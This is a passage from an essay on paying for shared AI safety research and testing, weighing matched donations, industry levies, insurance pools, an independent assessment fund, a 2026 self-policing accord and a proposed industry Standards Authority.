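A government could match developers' contributions to published safety research. Officials could then tell which projects the industry found useful by seeing which ones developers helped pay for. A developer that exaggerated its interest would lose money, unlike in a survey.

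Collusion could ruin this. Suppose each of the five developers has a pet project that is useless to the others. If it gives $1 million to its own project, the sponsor adds nothing. But the five could agree to spread their money, with each giving $200,000 to every pet project. Each project would then receive

(5 × √0.2)² = 5

or $5 million. The developers would spend $5 million in all, and the sponsor would add $20 million for research that doesn't deserve a subsidy. With only five companies, whose managers already meet to discuss safety, such a deal would be easy to make and might need no more than a hint.

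Splitting a donation has a similar effect. If one company passed $1 million through 100 people who each gave $10,000, the project would receive $100 million under the formula. A sponsor can check the identities of five companies more easily than those of thousands of strangers online, but it would need rules about donations from the companies' subsidiaries, staff and investors.

Buterin has suggested reducing the subsidy when the same pairs of donors keep supporting the same projects. This would catch some collusion among developers, but it would also penalise them for honestly agreeing about which tests are useful, as they often should. A panel of experts could reject projects that help only one company, and the sponsor could cap what it adds to any project. But the more the panel decides, the more the scheme resembles an ordinary grant programme.

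### Making everyone pay

A levy stops any developer from doing better by refusing to pay. If the law makes each of the five developers in the first example pay 20 cents towards every dollar of shared research, they all gain.

Australian grain growers fund research this way. They pay a levy of about 1% of the value of their crop. Most of the levy goes to the Grains Research and Development Corporation, and the government adds money up to a limit. Growers who pay for a better variety of wheat can all use it. But growers mostly sell into a world market, so they have less reason than AI developers to mind helping each other.

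A small levy on AI companies would raise a lot compared with the voluntary funds. If developers had combined revenue of $50 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project has in total. Unlike SEMATECH's minimum dues, the levy could exempt small companies without losing much money.

The difficult part is choosing the rate, because it should depend on how much the research is worth to everybody. Companies still have a reason to understate its value to them if their bills depend on their answers. Officials would have to set a rate by judgement and revise it as they saw what research the money produced.

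Part of the case for a levy also supports funding the research from ordinary taxes. Preventing an AI disaster protects people who have never used an AI model, so there is no obvious reason for developers to pay for all of the research. But developers create the risk, and a levy that rises with their activity makes them bear some of its cost.

Neither kind of tax stops free-riding between countries. If Britain alone taxes its companies or citizens to fund published research, developers everywhere can use the results. Like the companies, the three governments behind the Alignment Project are voluntary contributors, though they have larger budgets.

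### Insurance pools

An insurer that has to pay for AI accidents gains when developers become safer. Each of the six developers has a 5% chance of an accident, which a $12 million tool would cut to 1%. If the insurer covers $100 million of losses per accident, the tool lowers its expected claims by $4 million for each developer, or $24 million in all. An insurer that covered all six would therefore profit by paying for the tool itself and giving it to everyone, which would turn what Olson calls an intermediate group into a privileged one.

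If three competing insurers each covered two developers, none would save more than $8 million, so none would pay for the tool alone. A shared pool avoids this problem. Over time it would probably have to pass the savings on to its customers through lower premiums, but if the developers owned the pool, they would benefit.

Insurance also gives careless companies more reason than careful ones to install safety tools. If a developer has a 20% chance of an accident and a premium that covers the risk is $20 million, a tool that reduces the chance to 4% would save it $16 million, more than any of its careful rivals would save.

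Under the Price-Anderson Act, each American nuclear operator must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators share the excess, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The money goes to victims rather than researchers, but because each operator has a financial stake in the safety of every other reactor, it has a reason to care whether safety research reaches even the least careful plant.

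AI insurers would find it harder to set premiums. Nobody has enough data on serious AI accidents to know whether a company's risk is 5% or 20%, and an insurer that charged every company the same would reward carelessness. The worst disasters could also cost more than any pool could pay. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) think lower premiums could encourage developers to have their models tested, but only alongside strong liability laws. Without such laws, an insured company might owe its victims very little, and the insurer would have little to gain from preventing an accident.

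### A fund that chooses the testers

Koivula and Tlaie also propose a way to pay for the tests. Their precedent is a German association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a boiler explosion killed one person at a brewery in 1865. It inspected and insured steam boilers and grew into the TÜV organisations that now certify cars and medical devices.

Under their plan, AI companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Leading companies were then spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year on equipment and buildings, so each would owe about $10 million to $50 million. That is similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

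The plan's main purpose is to keep assessors independent. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen as a warning. The firm audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud. If a fund pays the assessor, a developer can't punish a harsh report by taking its business elsewhere. The plan would also rotate assessors after a set period, give them a protected way to report interference, and penalize companies that retaliate.

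A developer could still retaliate by restricting access to its next model, so the penalties would have to cover this too.

Capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge because some developers rent most of their computing power. Unless rent counted, Amazon would owe money for building data centres while Anthropic owed nothing for using them. Including rent would mean Anthropic owed about $5.5 million a year on its ten-year, $110 billion contract with Amazon's cloud. Total computing use would be a fairer measure of how much testing a developer is likely to need.

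Koivula and Tlaie also don't explain what would make a reluctant company pay. They want the Frontier Model Forum, whose membership is voluntary, to start the fund, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. A fixed percentage makes it easier for willing companies to agree on their shares, but a company can still decline. Koivula and Tlaie also cited the AI Safety Fund as an example of independent management, with the Meridian Institute as manager, but the Forum has since replaced the institute.

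Six companies accepted nearly the opposite arrangement in 2026. On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, as did Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Trump said the companies understood that they "have to self-police" (NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)). In December, each company agreed to hire its own external auditor by the end of the month. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

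A developer that hires its own auditor pays to have its models checked, so it isn't free-riding. But each auditor depends on the company it audits, as Arthur Andersen depended on Enron. Better auditing methods are still a public good, and if six developers each hire their own auditor, nobody has much reason to develop and publish them.

### FINRA and the planned Standards Authority

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in September 2026, could make shared testing more systematic. It is modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that gets no tax money. American brokerage firms pay FINRA annual charges based on their revenue and the number of brokers they employ, a small fee on trades, and charges for services such as registering staff. FINRA also collects fines, and its total revenue exceeds $1 billion a year. Membership is compulsory for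 most firms, so they have little choice but to pay.

The idea for an AI version came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called in July for an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He wrote that funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The money would pay for skilled staff and the computing power that large-scale tests need.

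The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, Stan reports, so they decided to go ahead on their own. 李 writes in a Chinese account of the plan, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, that the White House had told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

The Authority would support outside testing before models are released, set rules for reporting accidents and security breaches, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. Some members wanted it to supplement the work of CAISI, the American government's testing centre, because they doubted CAISI had the resources to keep up.

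Reports of the plan in September gave no budget or cost-sharing formula. The founders had also not settled the membership rules, which they would need before dividing the costs. If a testing programme cost $200 million a year, split equally, three founders would pay about $67 million each, while the six companies in the White House accord would pay about $33 million each.

Getting the other three to join would be hard. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed new AI rules. 李 reports that the first evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though the Authority might include them later if their models became capable enough. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere,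 accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

Published standards are a public good, so a developer outside the Authority could follow them without paying. The Authority could keep its standards open and charge for certificates. If banks, hospitals or insurers insisted on a certified model, developers would have a commercial reason to pay, and developers that didn't pay could still use the safety rules. This is the same compromise as publishing a safety test and selling the software that runs it. Certification would also give the founders power over their competitors' sales, so people independent of the founders would need to control it. The fees would also have to be low enough for small companies.

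Congress could make some of the payment compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress by early December. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent organisations to check models, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. If approval depended on a test that the developer had to pay for, a developer that refused to pay could not release its model. Testers could then charge enough to cover developing better tests, and publish those tests for everyone.
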